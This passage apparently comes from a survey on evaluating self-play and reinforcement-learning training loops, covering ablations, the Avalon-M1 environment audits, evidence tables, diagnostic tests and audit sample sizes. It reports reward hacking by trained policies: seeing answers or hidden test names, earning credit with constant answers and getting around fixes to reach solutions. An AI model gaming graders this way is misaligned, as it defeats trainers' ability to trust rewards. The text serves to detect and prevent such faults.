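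Replacing a component with a useless one can show how much of the gain depends on that component working, which freezing it can't. PasoDoble normally rewards the solver for matching the proposer's answer. With Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the average score from 24.6% to 38.3%. When correctly formatted answers received a random reward and all others received zero, the score still reached 32.2%, so more than half of the gain didn't require rewarding correct answers. When answers in any format received random rewards, the score fell below 1%.

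Freezing the solver is less useful if the team measures only the solver's final score. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) found that removing solver training caused one of the largest drops in performance in its system, which writes and solves optimization problems. This result shows that the solver needs training, but it doesn't show which part of the loop is failing. Freezing the solver is more useful for checking whether the proposer's tasks become narrower or less valid even when the solver doesn't change.

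Freezing a component can also change how much training the model receives. In Absolute Zero, one model both proposes tasks and solves them, and Chae and colleagues found that its outputs stayed more varied when they stopped updating it as a proposer. They suggest that the normal run loses variety faster because both roles update the same weights. A fair comparison would therefore also include a frozen run and a normal run with the same total amount of updating.

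### Auditing 147 environments during training

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring on a much larger scale in *Avalon-M1*. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The training used 147 environments with about 2.2 million tasks in fields such as software, science and finance.

The researchers had audited the environments before training, but they kept auditing throughout the run. Every one to three days, they examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. For each session, a record held every result that a tool returned, every error, and the reason the session ended. They then ran four kinds of check:

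- rules that should hold in every session, such as one final result and a finite reward
- the share of sessions that ended because of a software failure
- patterns in the agents' actions and the environment's responses that suggested access to the grader or the solution
- clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, along with the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment

For those top sessions, the researchers rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits and checked what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything, because an unusual pattern can have a harmless cause.

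Clusters of identical scores are a useful warning and easy to check for. In one programming environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly the same score. The programs submitted in those sessions gave the same response to every test, which earned 75% of the best honest score because most tests expected that response. A histogram of scores would have revealed the cluster, but the average reward would not.

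The audits led to 305 fixes in the code of 114 environments. The table lists some of the main categories, which overlap.

| Fault | Environments with a fix |
|---|---|
| The model could see answers, grading criteria or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| A crash, stall or resource limit ended the session | 49 |
| The grading was wrong or the task was broken | 34 |
| Agents on the same team interfered with one another's files or grading | 24 |
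| The environment blocked honest work or hid its results | 23 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |

Public collections also had faults. SWE-Gym let agents access the reference fix, and TMax-15K, a collection of command-line tasks, was missing reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

Zarov and colleagues found many types of fault in rollouts before they found them in the code. A trained policy makes so many attempts that it will try things a reviewer didn't think of. It may also find a way around a fix. An audit after one fix found that 24 of 66 sessions still obtained the solution in a different way. Their average score was 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

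They also warn that software failures scored as zero aren't random. For example, if long, careful attempts are more likely to run out of memory, the policy learns to avoid making them. Fixes can do similar harm. Some safeguards rejected legitimate work, so the researchers tested new ones on rollouts before relying on them.

The checks deliberately searched for suspicious sessions, so the number of fixes is not a defect rate. It also doesn't measure how much the repairs improved the model. Each repair changed an environment during training, so a fall in reward afterward could mean the repair had closed a loophole. A team can test this by scoring the same checkpoint in both versions of the environment, but only if it saved the old version.

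### Minimum evidence for fixed and generated tasks

The survey by Yang and colleagues recommends different evidence depending on how much of the loop changes during training.

| Training setup | Evidence about the policy | Evidence about feedback | Evidence about tasks and environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks, reusable evaluator such as a reward model | Tests in the same domain and elsewhere, scored by an outside evaluator | Accuracy, calibration, robustness and bias on separate data | Coverage and shifts in the mix |
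| Fixed tasks, reward without human evaluation | Held-out scores, plus stability or sound reasoning where relevant | An audit suited to the reward, such as how easily majority votes change | Performance across different fixed tasks and environments |
| Self-generated tasks or environments | Fixed tests separate from the generated tasks, including transfer | Agreement with an independent verifier, a program or occasional human audits | Diversity, learnability, novelty, validity, solvability and transfer |
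| Policy, rewards and tasks all adapting | External scores throughout the run | Drift between training reward and an external evaluation | Stability and diversity over time, plus freezing experiments |

For every setup, a team should test in the training domain and at least one other, use equal amounts of computation in comparisons, and check widely used benchmarks for contamination. If a language model supplies the reward, the final evaluation should use a judge from a different model family.

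The list is a sensible minimum, but it includes no threshold for acceptable drift and no guidance on audit size. A team could report every item and still miss a fault because its measurements were weak. According to the paper, a lasting gap between training reward and external scores is a sign of trouble but does not identify the cause.

### From a warning sign to the next test

Most warning signs have several possible causes, and the best next test is one that would give different results under each.

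| Warning sign | Rival explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises but external scores don't | Easier tasks, a more lenient verifier, errors the policy learned to exploit, or skills that don't transfer | Cross-score old and new policies, tasks and verifiers |
| Training reward is flat but external scores rise | Harder tasks or a stricter verifier | Run the current policy on saved early tasks with the original verifier |
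| The solve rate on new tasks falls | Harder tasks, wrong labels, a broken environment or a weaker policy | Run an old checkpoint on the same tasks and independently check a sample of failures |
| Fewer groups carry a gradient | Tasks too easy or too hard, nearly identical attempts, or a verifier that accepts everything | Count all-pass and all-fail groups separately, then read attempts from each |
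| Many sessions have exactly the same score | A trivial answer earns credit, the score has a natural limit, or the grader returns a default | Inspect the raw logs and submit empty and constant answers |
| Diversity falls | A repetitive proposer, deliberate focus or a stricter filter | Compare tasks before and after filtering, using the same measure |
| Rejections rise | More defective tasks, unsuitable difficulty or a failing checker | Run every check on a sample of rejected tasks |
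| Reward drops after a software update | A new environment fault or a closed loophole | Score one checkpoint in the old and new versions |

A team may need two or three of these tests, because faults can occur together. When the solve rate falls, for instance, the new tasks may be both harder and less accurately labeled. Training a fresh model on saved tasks can show whether the tasks are still useful, but it takes more compute than the tests in the table.

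### How many tasks to audit

Many of these tests end with someone checking tasks or attempts by hand. Wan and colleagues found in their survey of robot verifiers that scores become less trustworthy as they get easier to produce and more frequent. The most reliable checks therefore usually take too many resources to run on everything, so a team has to choose a sample.

Even if a random sample of 60 tasks contains no defects, the defect rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. If a share *d* of tasks is defective, the chance that the sample contains no defects is (1 − *d*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *d* is 4.9%. For a sample with no defects, 3 divided by the sample size approximates this upper limit. If the sample of 60 contains one defect, the limit rises to about 8%.

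The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every defect. If they notice only 70%, the true defect rate could still be about 7% even when they find none in a sample of 60. The calculation also applies only to the tasks in the pool at the time, so reviewers need new samples while the proposer is still training. For a system like Avalon-M1, reviewing 60 tasks from each of 147 environments would take 8,820 reviews per round, which is why automated checks that point reviewers to suspicious sessions are appealing.

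A random sample of tasks may also misrepresent the tasks that drive training, because the curriculum uses some tasks more often than others and many groups produce no gradient. To estimate how many updates come from defective tasks, the team should sample from the groups that produce a gradient.

Reviewers can find more defects by checking never-solved tasks, which often have faulty tests or labels. When at most 20% of the solver's attempts in PasoDoble matched the proposer's answer, GPT-5 Mini agreed with that answer only 31% of the time. Highly rewarded attempts are the natural place to look for loopholes. But ordinary tasks need review too, since false positives in SWE-Gym were common at every level of difficulty.

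When a team samples some groups more heavily, it has to weight the results to estimate the overall rate. Suppose reviewers check 100 tasks from each of three groups in a pool of 10,000:

| Group | Tasks in pool | Defects in 100 reviewed | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 1,000 | 60 | 10% × 60% = 6.0% |
| Highest average reward | 1,000 | 20 | 10% × 20% = 2.0% |
| All others | 8,000 | 4 | 80% × 4% = 3.2% |

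The reviewers found defects in 84 of 300 tasks, or 28%, but the weighted estimate for the pool is 11.2%. Its margin of error is about 3 points, slightly smaller than a simple random sample of 300 would give. The main advantage is that the team learns much more about never-solved tasks, since a simple random sample would contain only about 30 of them. Reviewing only the top few sessions, as in part of the Avalon-M1 audits, can prove that a loophole exists, but the results can't be weighted to estimate how common it is.

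### When a check becomes part of training

A measurement is no longer independent once training optimizes for it. R-Diverse and Prism, for example, used the same embeddings to reward variety and to measure it. A judge that filters tasks and an unseen panel that a team uses as a reward also lose their independence.

A check becomes less reliable when a team uses it to choose among checkpoints, even if no model trains on it. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all exactly 80% accurate, and a team tests each on a fresh sample of 100 problems. The highest score will be about 87% on average, purely by luck. The team would need to test the chosen checkpoint on new problems to estimate its accuracy fairly.

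Repairs create the same problem. After a team fixes every defect that an audit found, repeating the audit on the same tasks will make them look nearly perfect. A fair test uses newly sampled tasks and, if possible, a method that was not used for the repairs, such as the second search program that Zhang and colleagues ran on their repaired websites.
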